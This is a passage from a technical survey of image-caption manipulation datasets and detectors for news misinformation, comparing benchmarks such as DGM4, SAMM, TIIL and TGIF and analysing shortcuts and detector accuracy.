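When swapping captions, the researchers accepted a new caption only if its meaning was far from the original's. This kept the new caption from describing the photograph by accident, but it also made the contradiction larger. They then combined original and altered photographs with original and altered captions, and applied blur, compression or similar damage to half the pairs.

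DGM4 has 77,426 genuine pairs and 152,574 fakes. The published counts imply that 90,440 of the fakes have only an altered face, 29,441 only an altered caption, and 32,693 both. Only about a fifth of the fakes therefore have the clashing double edits the dataset is known for. In many of the others, the image and caption also conflict because a swapped face no longer belongs to the person named in the caption, but a detector can detect this mismatch only if it has information about what that person looks like.

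Shao and colleagues also built a detector, HAMMER, which became the usual baseline. It converts the photograph and the caption into vectors. Training pulls the vectors of genuine pairs together and pushes those of manipulated pairs apart, so a poor match becomes a sign of manipulation. Attention layers then combine the two sets of vectors, and HAMMER outputs whether the pair was manipulated, the type of change, a box around the altered face and a list of altered words. If a picture and caption were edited together so that they agree, this training would require the network to push their vectors apart.

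HAMMER classified 86.4% of DGM4's pairs correctly. About 66% of the pairs are fake, so a detector that flagged every pair would score about 66%. Li, Yang and colleagues (2025) later reached 90.3% with a different detector in *Unleashing the Potential of Consistency Learning*.

### How much does the contradiction help?

A shortcut is a feature that separates real from fake in one dataset but isn't evidence of manipulation in general. A contradiction between an image and its caption can be a shortcut. A detector could score well on separately altered pairs by checking only whether the image and caption match, without learning how editing changes pixels.

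One way to test for this is to remove half of each pair. Shao and colleagues trained versions of HAMMER that received only the image or only the caption, and tested them on parts of DGM4 with the corresponding type of manipulation:

| Test material | Input | Accuracy | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image manipulations | Image only | 86.1% | 0.940 |
| Image manipulations | Image and caption | 86.8% | 0.944 |
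| Caption manipulations | Caption only | 72.2% | 0.757 |
| Caption manipulations | Image and caption | 87.4% | 0.934 |

The image helped a great deal in finding altered captions, as expected if HAMMER was relying on contradictions. But the caption hardly helped in finding altered faces, and about 81% of DGM4's fakes contain an altered face. Two older face-forgery detectors, which process no text, scored between 82% and 83% on the image manipulations. A contradiction between image and caption is therefore a strong clue for some of DGM4's fakes but nearly irrelevant to most.

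Li and colleagues' detector explicitly compares each image patch and each word with the rest of its own medium and with the other medium. Adding all these comparisons raised accuracy only from 90.0% to 90.3%. The comparisons helped more with locating the altered face, raising the average IoU from 0.81 to 0.84. But the version without them still processed the photograph and caption together, so it may already have learned to use contradictions between the two.

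Altered text can also be detected without the image. TamperedNews, a dataset from 2020, replaces the names of people, places and events in news articles with other names. Luo and colleagues trained a language model on the names alone and had it choose the genuine article out of two. It was right 90% of the time on one set of name changes, compared with 93% for the original system, which also used the image. On a set of changed places, it scored 96% and the original system scored 76%. The names in an article are normally related, and a random replacement breaks the pattern. *Unveiling Modality Bias* (2025) notes a similar problem with COSMOS, a dataset of news images with captions from different sources, on which methods that use only text can beat methods that use both text and images.

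HAMMER does much worse when a fake has neither a swapped face nor an obvious mismatch between the caption and the main subject. Singh, Amarsinghe and colleagues (2025), in *SGS*, tested it on DGM4+, an extension of DGM4 that places people in absurd settings. In one example, Donald Trump stands in front of an erupting volcano, and the caption describes him commenting on it. HAMMER's accuracy on 4,632 such images was 19.1%. Singh and colleagues attribute the failure partly to HAMMER's focus on faces and partly to the match between the caption and the person. The images also differ from HAMMER's training data in other ways, so the drop in accuracy doesn't isolate the effect of that match.

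One simple proposed remedy uses a captioning model to describe the person and the background separately, and a language model to measure how similar the descriptions are. It flagged 94.3% of the images in a test, but every image was fake, so the false-positive rate is unknown. A genuine portrait could easily produce two unrelated descriptions, such as "a man in a suit" and "a brick wall", and be wrongly flagged.

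### SAMM: change the face, then the words

In *Beyond Artificial Misalignment*, Shen, Wang and colleagues (2025) argue that real forgers usually keep the picture and the words consistent, and that datasets with random mismatches are unrealistic and too easy. Their alternative, SAMM, has 260,970 image-caption pairs, of which about 111,000 are genuine, 80,000 have a swapped face and 69,000 have a changed expression. Every fake also has an altered caption.

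The researchers collected news photographs with at least one person in them and removed images that were too similar to the rest. They also compiled a portfolio of celebrities, with three photographs of each and notes on gender, year of birth, occupation and achievements. They then made each face-swap fake in four steps:

1. They chose a random celebrity from the portfolio and inserted the face into the photograph with SimSwap or InfoSwap, the same two programs that Shao and colleagues had used.
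2. Qwen2.5, a language model, listed the names in the caption.
3. Qwen2-VL, a related model that also processes images, worked out which name belonged to the face that had been there before.
4. The software replaced that name with the celebrity's and recorded which words had changed.

For the expression edits, Qwen2-VL classified each face as happy or sad, and an editing program reversed the expression. Qwen2.5 then added a matching emotion to the caption without changing the event. The researchers inspected 500 outputs from each of the language models' tasks and found more than 95% acceptable.

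This makes the name fit the face and the emotion fit the expression, but the rest of the caption still describes the original event. One fake puts a Gulf prince in a police truck outside a court in Port-au-Prince. The added emotions can also be clumsy. One caption describes the Greek politician Yannis Varoufakis as "under a cloud due to his current sadness". Shen and colleagues criticise earlier datasets for "purposeless tampering", but they too chose the new faces at random.

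The RamDG detector looks up the names from the caption in the celebrity portfolio and adds the photographs and notes to its input. The idea is that someone who knows Messi as a footballer will doubt a report that he won the Nobel Prize in Literature. After training on SAMM, RamDG classified 94.7% of the pairs correctly and HAMMER 92.4%. RamDG's accuracy was 91.0% without the portfolio, 91.2% with only the photographs and 93.7% with only the notes. The notes probably help because a random celebrity is often an unlikely subject for the story.

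### MDSM: a model writes the new caption

In *The Coherence Trap*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) went further and had a model write entire captions. Their dataset, MDSM, contains 441,423 image-caption pairs based on material from the *Guardian*, the *New York Times*, the *Washington Post*, *USA Today* and the BBC. After swapping the largest face in a photograph, they updated the list of people in it and gave the list and the edited photograph to Qwen2-VL, which wrote a matching caption. For expression edits, they instructed the model to concentrate on the face.

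This gives more fluent captions than replacing single words, though they can be bland. In one, two public figures "discuss global innovation and future collaborations in high-level meeting". MDSM also has fakes that keep the original caption. Some of these have a swapped face and a corrected name in the caption, and others have a changed expression. Another group pairs an invented caption with an unedited photograph.

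Zhang and colleagues trained several detectors on pairs from one newspaper and tested them on all five outlets. After training on the *Guardian*, their own detector, AMD, averaged 88.2% accuracy, compared with 84.1% for FKA-Owl, a much larger detector built on a vision-language model, and 74.3% for HAMMER. After training on the *New York Times*, the figures were 84.0%, 81.6% and 71.0%. AMD identified expression edits more reliably than invented captions.

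Seven general-purpose vision-language models with no training on the task averaged only 22% to 39% accuracy. This is worse than tossing a coin, presumably because the models accepted most pairs as genuine and most pairs were fake.

SAMM and MDSM alter images with face-swapping programs and expression editors based on generative adversarial networks (GANs), an older type of image generator. Neither uses text-guided diffusion to edit the scene. One of their tools, StyleCLIP, follows a text prompt, but it only changes faces. None of these tools could turn the delegate's umbrella into a placard. The caption and image agree because the words are fitted to an edited face, and face edits cover only a small part of what a false caption might claim.

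### Does agreement make detection harder?

Shen and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues both say that fakes are harder to detect when the image and caption agree. The scores of untuned vision-language models seem to support this. On SAMM, four such models from 2024 and 2025 scored between 55.1% and 64.1%, while flagging every pair as fake would score about 57%. These models can check whether a caption describes a picture, but in SAMM it usually does, in both real and fake pairs.

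The trained detector HAMMER scored 86.4% on DGM4 in its original paper and 92.4% on SAMM, the dataset with matching captions, so it made about half as many errors on SAMM. The two datasets contain different shares of fakes, but that doesn't explain the improvement, because AUROC, which doesn't depend on those shares, also rose from 0.932 to 0.979.

Zhang and colleagues allow a closer comparison, since they trained and tested the same five detectors on *Guardian* material from both DGM4 and MDSM:

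| Detector | Accuracy on DGM4 | Accuracy on MDSM |
|---|---|---|
| ViLT | 68.3% | 85.3% |
| HAMMER | 78.3% | 78.5% |
| HAMMER++ | 79.1% | 81.0% |
| FKA-Owl | 83.0% | 92.6% |
| AMD | 84.6% | 91.4% |

All five did at least as well on MDSM. If agreement were a major obstacle for trained detectors, we would expect them to do worse there, unless something else made MDSM easier.

The most likely explanation is that the edited faces contain traces of the editing. A face-swapping program generates a new face, often at a different resolution from the photograph, and blends it in. The skin on the face may be smoother than on the neck, or the image noise may change at the jawline. A matching caption doesn't hide these traces. In DGM4 and SAMM, the same four programs made the swaps and expression edits, so a detector needs to learn only a few kinds of trace.

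These traces are more useful in SAMM because every fake there has an edited face. A detector that ignored captions but recognised every edited face, with no false alarms, would score 100% on SAMM. On DGM4 it would miss the 29,441 fakes in which only the caption changed, giving it an accuracy of 87.2%, slightly above HAMMER's.

Two of Shen and colleagues' results fit this explanation. HAMMER was still 92.0% accurate on pairs about people absent from its training data, so it can't have depended much on knowing their identities. Qwen2.5-VL with 3 billion parameters reached 82.0% after training on SAMM, while an untuned version with 72 billion parameters scored 55.1%. The small model must have learned something from SAMM that the large one didn't use, and traces of editing are an obvious candidate.

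The captions may also contain signs of editing. HAMMER was better at finding the altered words in SAMM than in DGM4, with F1 scores (which combine precision and recall) of 84.3 and 71.4. An unexpected remark about someone's sadness could stand out in a news caption whatever the picture shows. Shen and colleagues didn't test detectors on images or captions alone, so it's unknown how much each contributes to detection.

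Adding more pairs and more kinds of edit to a dataset doesn't necessarily remove such clues. In *Cultivating Forensic Reasoning for Generalizable Multimodal Manipulation Detection*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) extended MDSM to 704,456 pairs, adding replaced backgrounds and wholly generated images from models such as Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX.1. HAMMER, trained on the *Guardian* part, scored 90.7% on *Guardian* pairs but only 63.5% on *USA Today* pairs. Wang and colleagues argue that detectors trained only to give the right label tend to fit superficial artifacts. That would explain the drop, though the two outlets' photographs and captions also differ.

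None of these comparisons isolates the effect of agreement between image and caption. DGM4 and SAMM differ in their source photographs, the share of fakes, how the text was altered and the number of fakes with an edited face. They also differ in size, which affects detection scores. HAMMER scored only 85.7% on SAMM when trained on 20,000 pairs. MDSM differs from DGM4 in most of the same ways. Agreement could make each fake somewhat harder to detect while the other differences make the dataset easier overall.

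Shen and colleagues retrained HAMMER on SAMM before testing it, so its score shows that a detector can learn to recognise SAMM's fakes. It does not show whether a detector trained on separately altered pairs, such as those in DGM4, would recognise them. To find out, researchers would have to train a detector on DGM4 and test it on SAMM without retraining.

A cleaner experiment would pair one face-swapped photograph with two altered captions, one naming the person whose face was inserted and one naming somebody else. The same language model would write both captions in the same style, with equally plausible stories. If a detector caught the second pair more often, the contradiction between the face and the name would explain the difference, because the image would be identical in both pairs. Researchers have run a controlled test of a related property, the plausibility of the edit itself,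 but neither SAMM nor MDSM includes such matched pairs.

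## How are an edited photograph and its new caption made together?

Shen and colleagues first swapped a face in the photograph, then changed the caption to fit. In AutoSplice (2023), a person first replaces a word in the caption, and editing software then changes the photograph to match. Later datasets keep this basic idea but automate more of the decisions.

### From a changed word to a changed picture

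Jia and colleagues started with Visual News, a collection of over a million captioned photographs from the *Guardian*, the BBC, *USA Today* and the *Washington Post*. They needed objects that appeared in both a photograph and its caption. The program Detic outlined and labelled the objects in each photograph, and the program spaCy picked out the nouns in the caption. For the delegate's photograph, Detic might list a person, an umbrella and a door, while spaCy lists "delegate", "umbrella" and "hall". The umbrella is on both lists, so it is a candidate for replacement.

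Five students then confirmed that the object matched the word and typed in a replacement, which had to be "similar but inconsistent with the original term and image". "Placard" would qualify because a delegate could plausibly hold one, but "parasol" would not, because the original photograph might still fit the caption. The students also checked the new caption's grammar.

DALL-E 2 received the photograph with the umbrella erased, along with the whole altered caption, and inpainted the hole. The outline of the erased umbrella served as the edit mask. The model returned three versions per request, and the annotators discarded those with obvious flaws. An image stayed in the dataset only if at least three annotators gave it the same label. This left 3,621 edits, which Jia and colleagues combined with 2,273 authentic photographs. If the edits were made from those photographs, the annotators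 kept an average of about 1.6 of every three versions, or fewer if some photographs yielded no usable edit.

The news photographs were JPEG files and DALL-E 2's outputs were not, so a detector could have separated the two by file format. Jia and colleagues therefore resized the edits to match the originals and saved each one as a JPEG at three quality levels, 100, 90 and 75, where a lower number means stronger compression. *PhotoHolmes* (2024), a paper on a software library for forgery detection, presents the three versions as a way to measure how well a detector works on compressed images.

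### How well detectors found the edits

Jia and colleagues tested five image-level detectors that had learned from ProGAN images and had never encountered a DALL-E 2 edit. They then fine-tuned four of them on 60% of AutoSplice and tested them on the rest. These are the results for edits saved at quality 100:

| Detector | AUROC before fine-tuning | AUROC after | Edits caught after | Authentic images flagged after |
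|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN-aug | 0.597 | 0.979 | 98.1% | 37.2% |
| ResNet50 Nodown | 0.750 | not fine-tuned | – | – |
| BeyondtheSpectrum | 0.547 | 0.797 | 78.5% | 34.1% |
| PSM | 0.586 | 0.880 | 84.7% | 25.7% |
| GLFF | 0.572 | 0.926 | 77.6% | 7.7% |

Before fine-tuning, even the best detector, ResNet50 Nodown, was of little practical use. It ranked edits above authentic images fairly often, but at its normal threshold it caught only 7% of the edits. At quality 90 it caught 0.4%.

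Fine-tuning helped a great deal, but CNN-aug, which had the highest AUROC (0.979), also flagged 37.2% of authentic images. Its balanced accuracy was therefore about 80%, lower than GLFF's 85%. Given that AUROC, a stricter threshold would probably have removed many of the false alarms.

The edited and authentic test images also differed in compression. Jia and colleagues fine-tuned the detectors on edits at quality 75, the same as the authentic photographs, to keep compression from becoming a clue. In the tests, however, the edits were at quality 100 or 90 and the authentic photographs were still at 75. The generated regions could therefore retain fine detail that stronger compression would have removed, and a detector could score higher by treating that detail as a sign of generation. CNN-aug's AUROC was 0.979 at quality 100 and 0.948 at 90. Jia and colleagues gave no result for edits at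 75, the only setting that matches the authentic photographs, so the published scores may overstate how well the detectors recognise the edits themselves.

Compression also affected localizers. Jia and colleagues tested seven without fine-tuning. CAT-Net, which detects traces of compression, did best, with an IoU of 0.648 at quality 100 and 0.579 at quality 90. PSCC-Net's IoU fell from 0.447 to 0.036, and the other five never exceeded 0.289. After fine-tuning, PSCC-Net reached 0.794 at quality 100 and 0.693 at quality 90, and it correctly classified 99.3% of the pixels in authentic images, while CAT-Net hardly improved. Most localizers performed poorly on large edited regions.

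Researchers still use AutoSplice to test whether detectors recognise edits from a source they weren't trained on. *Hypothesis-Evidence Interaction for Localizing Open-Ended Image Forgeries* (2026) reports that a new localizer, trained on a different set of AI edits, raised the best F1 score on AutoSplice from 0.556 to 0.641. PSCC-Net scored 0.862 in 2023 after fine-tuning on AutoSplice, so training on AutoSplice itself seems to help more than three years of better methods, although the two papers may have tested differently.

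### Inconsistent and manipulated are different labels

TIIL is a later dataset of about 14,000 image-caption pairs from the same six researchers as AutoSplice. It also uses Visual News and DALL-E 2, but unlike in AutoSplice, people marked the region to replace. They then corrected the mask after the edit, because the new object can have a different outline from the old one, as when a placard replaces an umbrella.

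The main novelty was in how Huang and colleagues paired the images with captions. Each edit comes with an original photograph, an edited photograph, an original caption and an altered caption, which allow four combinations:

| Photograph shows | Caption mentions | Pairs in TIIL | Are they consistent? | Is the image manipulated? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Umbrella (original) | Umbrella (original) | 2,101 | Yes | No |
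| Placard (edited) | Placard (altered) | 5,000 | Yes | Yes |
| Umbrella (original) | Placard (altered) | 2,101 | No | No |
| Placard (edited) | Umbrella (original) | 5,037 | No | Yes |

The edited photograph and the altered caption form a jointly edited pair. TIIL labels this pair "consistent" because the caption describes the picture, although neither is true. When the unedited photograph has the placard caption, TIIL labels the pair "inconsistent".

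In these counts, knowing one label barely helps predict the other. A perfect forgery detector that called a pair inconsistent whenever its image was edited would be right about only the 5,037 pairs in the last row and the 2,101 in the first, for an accuracy of 50.1%. A perfect consistency checker would do no better at finding forgeries, because it would flag about half of the edited images (5,037 of 10,037) and half of the unedited ones (2,101 of 4,202).

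Neither label means "misleading". Only the first row of the table describes an honest news item. The last row pairs a true caption with a false picture, which still deceives a reader who believes the picture over the caption.

### When a fake matches its caption as well as a real photograph

Huang and colleagues used CLIP to score how well images match their captions. Real news pairs averaged 30.71, and DALL-E 2 edits with their matching captions averaged 31.03. TIIL's inconsistent pairs averaged 22.68, and photographs with randomly swapped captions averaged 12.39. If the scores are cosine similarities multiplied by 100, as is usual, the contradiction measure D = 1 − sim is about 0.693 for the average real pair and 0.690 for the average edit with its matching caption.

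The difference between 30.71 and 31.03 is too small to show that fakes generally match their captions better, especially as Huang and colleagues didn't report how much the scores vary. But it suggests that no threshold on this score could separate edited pairs from real ones. A threshold strict enough to reject most of the edits would probably reject most real news too, though it could still catch many of TIIL's inconsistent pairs and nearly all random swaps.

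A high CLIP score for the edits is unsurprising, because DALL-E 2 was given the altered caption as its instruction and generates images from CLIP image vectors, so CLIP is not an independent measure. Human annotators then removed poor outputs. A press photographer, by contrast, takes the picture before anyone writes the caption, and the caption often includes names, dates and events that the picture can't show.

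The measure can also miss a real contradiction. Zeng, Tonglet and colleagues (2026), in *MIC*, tested CLIP on MIC-Bench, which contains 4,406 news captions, each with its authentic photograph and an edited version. The caption stays the same, but the edit changes one detail, such as a flag, a uniform or a road sign, so that it no longer fits the place, culture or time of the event. CLIP's macro-F1, the average of its F1 scores for consistent and inconsistent pairs, was about 40%. Calling every pair consistent would give 33%, and guessing at random about 50%. A wrong flag barely changes the overall match between the picture and the words, and recognising the error takes knowledge of the world.

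Zeng and colleagues trained a vision-language model for the task. It scored 94.9%, or 90.3% when the inserted details were of kinds absent from its training data. In MIC-Bench, every inconsistent image is edited and every consistent one is authentic, so the model could have learned to recognise edits instead of contradictions. TIIL's four combinations prevent this. Zeng and colleagues report that, in a separate test, their model didn't rely solely on whether an image looked AI-generated. But it did noticeably worse on edits from a different editor, which suggests that it had partly adapted to the first editor's style.

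### Finding the contradictory region

Huang and colleagues' system, D-TIIL, marks the part of an image that contradicts its caption. Its first comparison of noise predictions gives a rough mask. Given the unedited umbrella photograph and the placard caption, D-TIIL inpaints a placard inside this mask. It then adjusts the caption's vectors to fit the new picture, as it earlier adjusted them to fit the original photograph. It compares the noise predictions for the two adjusted sets of vectors to produce the final mask.

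The second adjustment accounts for harmless differences between captions and photographs. The caption might not mention the steps or the delegate's coat, and a direct comparison could mark those too. After both adjustments, both sets of vectors should include such details, leaving umbrella versus placard as the main difference. This raised the mean IoU from 38.4% to 47.1%. The best alternative, which extracts attention maps from CLIP, reached 27.4%.

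D-TIIL decides whether an image and its caption are inconsistent by computing the CLIP similarity between the masked part of the image and the caption. Its AUROC was 0.870 and its accuracy 79.5%, only slightly better than the 0.842 and 76.8% for CLIP on the whole image. One genuine pair that it misclassified shows a clergyman posing in his office at an airport. Huang and colleagues suspect that the diffusion model interpreted the word "office" too literally.

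CCN, a detector that searches the web for other appearances of the image and the text, classified 80.1% of pairs correctly when both came unaltered from the internet, but only 68.0% when at least one was manipulated, because the web has no earlier copies of a newly edited picture. D-TIIL's accuracy fell less, from 82.8% to 79.2%, because it needs no outside sources. But D-TIIL can only find contradictions between an image and its text, so even if it worked perfectly, it would accept the picture of the delegate with the placard when the caption also mentions the placard.

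### Letting software choose the edit

TIIL needed six annotators to choose regions, write replacements and check the results. *T-IMPACT* (Singh, Yadav and Singh, 2026) automated nearly all of this. A Qwen vision-language model describes each news photograph literally and lists people, objects and signs that an editor could change. GroundingDINO draws a box around each of them, and SAM, a segmentation model, turns the box into an exact outline.

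A planning step then proposes removing an object, replacing it, inserting something new or changing an attribute such as colour. For removals, the inpainting program LaMa fills in the background. SDXL, a version of Stable Diffusion, makes the other edits. The software checks that the masked region has changed enough to be noticeable. Qwen also rewrites the headline. Its instructions refer to the same object and operation, so the picture and headline can follow the same plan.

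Only 5,096 of T-IMPACT's 98,786 examples, about 5%, change the image and text together. Another 48,677 change only the image, 35,357 change only the text, and 9,656 are untouched. Singh and colleagues say joint edits are few because it is difficult to keep both parts coherent. The dataset's total size is therefore a poor measure of how much a detector can learn from it about fakes whose image and text agree.

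OmniFake, a dataset of 98,592 samples described in *Towards Unified Multimodal Misinformation Detection in Social Media* (2025), also has a category for pairs in which both the image and the text were manipulated. This category covers combinations of operations such as swapping faces, replacing objects and rewriting captions. An image and its caption can both be changed without being made to agree, so a label like this doesn't identify jointly edited pairs.

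None of the four models tested did much better than guessing at telling T-IMPACT's manipulated pairs from its untouched ones. Their AUROCs ranged from 0.459, for HAMMER, to 0.526, for the vision-language model LLaVA-OneVision. The main results combine all the types of manipulation, so they don't show whether the joint edits were harder to detect than the others.

### Scoring how much an edit matters

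An edit that gives a construction worker glasses hardly changes the news, while replacing an umbrella with a placard could turn a bystander into a protester. Singh and colleagues tried to capture this difference with a severity score:

S = 0.35·T + 0.25·I + 0.20·C + 0.15·Sal + 0.05·(1 − Vis).

T reflects how important the type of object is, and I reflects how out of place the change is in its context. C measures contradiction, Sal measures how much the changed region attracts attention, and Vis measures how visible it is. Singh and colleagues chose the weights by judgment instead of fitting them to data.

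Suppose the placard edit has T = 0.6, I = 0.4, C = 0.8, Sal = 0.5 and Vis = 0.6, and the caption still mentions an umbrella. The score is 0.21 + 0.10 + 0.16 + 0.075 + 0.02 = 0.565. If someone then changes the caption to mention the placard, C might fall to 0.1 and the score to 0.425. This assumes that C measures conflict between the picture and the words, as the paper implies by calling it "multimodal contradiction". The more convincing fake would then get a lower severity score, unless the new caption raised one of the other terms.

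Three people rated the severity of 500 manipulated pairs, and their ratings had almost no relation to the score. The Spearman correlation, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and 0 when they are unrelated, was 0.025. It rose to 0.115 after Singh and colleagues used the ratings to calibrate the score. Their calibration can merge neighbouring scores but can't reverse their order, so it couldn't have fixed a poor ranking. The raters also didn't agree closely with each other. The correlation between one rater and the average of the other two was 0.428, and exact agreement was only 17.2%.

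Severity is worth measuring because a fact checker with a hundred suspicious posts has to decide which to examine first. But T-IMPACT's scores have a correlation of just 0.115 with readers' judgments, so a detector trained to predict them would mostly learn the formula, not what readers find serious. In the tests, the rankings of a model that received only the text had a higher correlation with the severity labels (0.347) than those of a model that also used visual features (0.312).

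### Starting from an intention to mislead

The annotators for AutoSplice started with an object in the photograph, such as an umbrella, and asked what could replace it. A propagandist would first decide what readers should believe, and then what to change. *Seeing Through Deception* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses this order to build the dataset DeceptionDecoded. For each of 2,000 news items from Visual News, GPT-4o specified an intention, made up of the areas of society to influence, such as public health or political polarisation, and a plan for influencing them. It then devised changes to carry out the plan.

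Each news item has six variants, three of the caption and three of the image. Each set of three contains a subtle distortion, a significant distortion and a faithful version. For example, one original caption describes local people placing flowers near the crash site of flight MH17. The subtle distortion describes them as "seemingly indifferent", and the significant one describes them as celebrating. Together, the variants make 12,000 examples, each with the original article for reference.

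DeceptionDecoded never changes both the image and the caption of the same example. For most of its altered images, GPT-4o wrote a description of the desired picture and the model FLUX.1 generated the whole scene from it, rather than editing a photograph. FLUX.1 also generated the faithful versions, so a detector can't identify the misleading images by traces of generation.

The altered pictures can still agree with their captions, because news captions leave out many details. A December 2014 photograph of a mountain road in California, from an article about a snow survey, has the caption "A sign warns drivers of the road conditions". In the misleading version, the sign warns of extreme heat, and the unchanged caption still describes the picture correctly. A forger could similarly add a placard to a photograph captioned "A delegate outside the hall" without changing the caption.

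Wu and colleagues gave 14 vision-language models the image, the caption and the reference article, and asked whether someone had distorted the news item to mislead. The models did much better with captions than with images. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which had the best average on images, detected 53.3% of the subtle distortions and 73.9% of the significant ones, and wrongly flagged 19.7% of the faithful versions. On captions, it detected 72.0% and 93.0%, respectively. Two small models, LLaVA-v1.6-7B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B, labeled every example honest.

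GPT-4o detected 21.8% of subtly misleading captions when it had only the image and the caption, and 70.2% when it also had the reference article, which readers and fact checkers often lack. The smaller GPT-4o-mini detected 36.8% from the caption and the article, but only 18.8% when it also received the image. Wu and colleagues conclude that smaller models rely too much on whether the image and the caption agree. A matching image can make such models more likely to accept a false caption, even when they have the evidence against it.

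In a later pilot, Wu and colleagues edited real news photographs with Google's Nano Banana. They made 200 subtle and 200 significant distortions and compared them with misleading scenes wholly generated by GPT-image-1:

| Model | Subtle, edited | Subtle, generated | Significant, edited | Significant, generated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 48.0% | 66.0% | 61.0% | 84.0% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 32.0% | 53.5% | 52.5% | 57.0% |
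| GPT-4o-mini | 22.5% | 47.5% | 41.5% | 61.5% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 21.5% | 37.0% | 41.0% | 46.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 6.0% | 9.0% | 11.5% | 18.0% |

All five models detected fewer of the edits. An edit keeps most of the original scene, so less of it may contradict the article. But edits were not always harder to detect than the FLUX.1 images. In samples of the same size, Qwen2.5-VL-72B detected 33.0% of the significant FLUX.1 distortions and 52.5% of the significant edits. The pilot included no faithful edits, so it doesn't measure how often the models would wrongly flag them. The five models are from 2024 and early 2025, and current ones may do considerably better.

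### Which edits end up in a dataset

The method of choosing objects limits what a dataset can contain, even before any human check. AutoSplice can include only edits to objects that the caption names and a program can outline, such as umbrellas, cars and dogs. This excludes changes to the year, the city or the number of people killed, although a false caption often depends on such details. TIIL is less restricted because its annotators could replace one named person with another. Their instructions give the example of changing the actor Chiwetel Ejiofor to Brad Pitt.

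The regions people choose also tend to be large. TIIL's masks cover 44.7% of the image on average, and 3,015 of its 5,037 edited regions are larger than 200 × 200 pixels. Only 474 are smaller than 100 × 100. A forger changing one word on the delegate's placard would make a much smaller edit than most in TIIL.

Fully automatic selection can produce edits that create no new story. *Multi-axis Analysis of Image Manipulation Localization* (Nichols, Appapogu and colleagues, 2026) presents AUDITS, a dataset that contains 271,527 manipulated news photographs. For most types of edit, the software picks an object at random and uses its category as the prompt, so it replaces a cat with another cat, for example. The new pixels are enough to train a localizer, a model that finds the edited region, but the original caption is as true as before.

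DeceptionDecoded leaves out any news item whose caption names a specific person, a sensible precaution against producing falsehoods about real people. As a result, the dataset has no examples of fakes that put a known politician in a compromising scene.

Human filtering then keeps mostly the kinds of edits the editor does well. Jia and colleagues introduced it partly because DALL-E 2 was poor at generating people and text, so the filter probably removed many edits of faces and signs. The 3,621 remaining images are more convincing than DALL-E 2's typical output, but they may be less like political misinformation, in which people and slogans are important. Newer editors are less limited in this way. MIC-Bench, made with GPT-Image-1.5, includes altered signs, flags, gestures and clothing.

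Discarding edits that look fake to people doesn't necessarily leave edits that are harder for software to find. Nichols and colleagues showed each of 4,950 images from AUDITS to three crowd workers and asked whether the marked object looked realistic. This gave them 1,905 high-quality and 1,507 low-quality images, and they compared four localizers on the two groups. The localizer EVP, trained and tested on news photographs, had an AUROC of 0.809 on the low-quality edits and 0.807 on the high-quality ones. Nearly all the other differences were below two percentage points. The localizers apparently used traces that have little to do with what people notice, so discarding clumsy edits may have made AutoSplice more realistic without making its edits much harder to find.

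A realistic image is not necessarily believable as misinformation. Jia and colleagues' annotators checked the images for visible flaws but were not told to consider whether anyone would want to spread the story. Huang and colleagues asked for replacements that suited the context and might mislead readers. Wu and colleagues had three graduate students compare 80 misleading images with the originals and judge whether an untrustworthy publisher might plausibly use them to deceive. By majority vote, the students judged that 87.5% might be used this way, but those images were scenes generated with FLUX.1, and the edited photographs have no comparable rating.

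## Which pixels of an edited photograph count as manipulated?

AutoSplice and TIIL have edit masks because the researchers gave DALL-E 2 a region to fill. Mask-free editors such as Qwen-Image-Edit regenerate every pixel, so researchers have to decide afterwards which pixels to label as edited, and a localizer has to find the edit in a picture that contains no original pixels.

### What regeneration removes

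In a spliced edit of the delegate's photograph, the doorway and the steps keep the camera's sensor noise and the traces of earlier JPEG compression. The pasted placard has neither, so a localizer can look for a region that lacks them.

When an edit regenerates the whole image, the autoencoder and the denoising steps remove most of the camera's traces from the unedited doorway as well as the edited placard, so the localizer has no untouched camera pixels to compare the placard with. Mareen, Karageorgiou and colleagues point out in their 2024 dataset paper, *TGIF*, that regenerating an image was already a known attack on forgery detection.

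TGIF is a dataset built to compare spliced edits, in which the generated region is pasted into the original photograph, with fully regenerated ones, in which the editor's whole output is kept. It uses 3,124 photographs from MS COCO, a public collection with captions and outlined objects. In each photograph, an object was replaced with a generated one of the same category, for example one cat with another. Each editor was given two masks, the object's outline and a rectangle around it, and generated three versions with each. The results from Stable Diffusion 2 (SD2) were saved both spliced and fully regenerated. Adobe Firefly, used in Photoshop, produced only spliced edits because it pastes its output into the original automatically. SDXL results were saved only as regenerated images, because SDXL discolours the whole image and a pasted region would have been obvious. This gave 24 edits per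 photograph, or 74,976 in all.

*TGIF2* (Mareen, Karageorgiou and colleagues, 2026), the extended version, has 271,788 edits in 19 subsets. It adds three variants of FLUX.1 (schnell, dev and Fill) and edits made inside random rectangles with an empty prompt. The rectangle edits test whether a localizer finds edits or just marks the most prominent object.

The researchers also measured how much the regenerated images differed from the originals outside the mask, where nothing was supposed to change. The peak signal-to-noise ratio there was 32.5 decibels for FLUX.1 schnell and dev, 27.1 for SD2 and 18.1 for SDXL. On a brightness scale from 0 to 255, these values correspond to typical errors of about 6, 11 and 32 levels.

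### Localizers and synthetic-image detectors

Mareen and colleagues tested eight existing localizers without further training. These are the average F1 scores:

| Localizer | Spliced, object | Spliced, random | Regenerated, object | Regenerated, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAT-Net | 0.87 | 0.92 | 0.04 | 0.01 |
| TruFor | 0.77 | 0.72 | 0.22 | 0.08 |
| MMFusion | 0.68 | 0.59 | 0.20 | 0.06 |
| ImageForensicsOSN | 0.25 | 0.09 | 0.20 | 0.08 |
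| Mantranet | 0.17 | 0.06 | 0.04 | 0.02 |
| PSCC-Net | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.03 | 0.04 |
| MVSS-Net++ | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| SPAN | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

All eight localizers failed on regenerated edits. For comparison, marking the entire picture as edited would score 0.22 when the edit covers an eighth of it. Only three of the eight worked well even on spliced edits. CAT-Net relies on compression traces, which explains why it fails so completely on regenerated edits. TruFor and MMFusion did worse on random rectangles than on objects, especially with FLUX.1, so they probably rely partly on object outlines.

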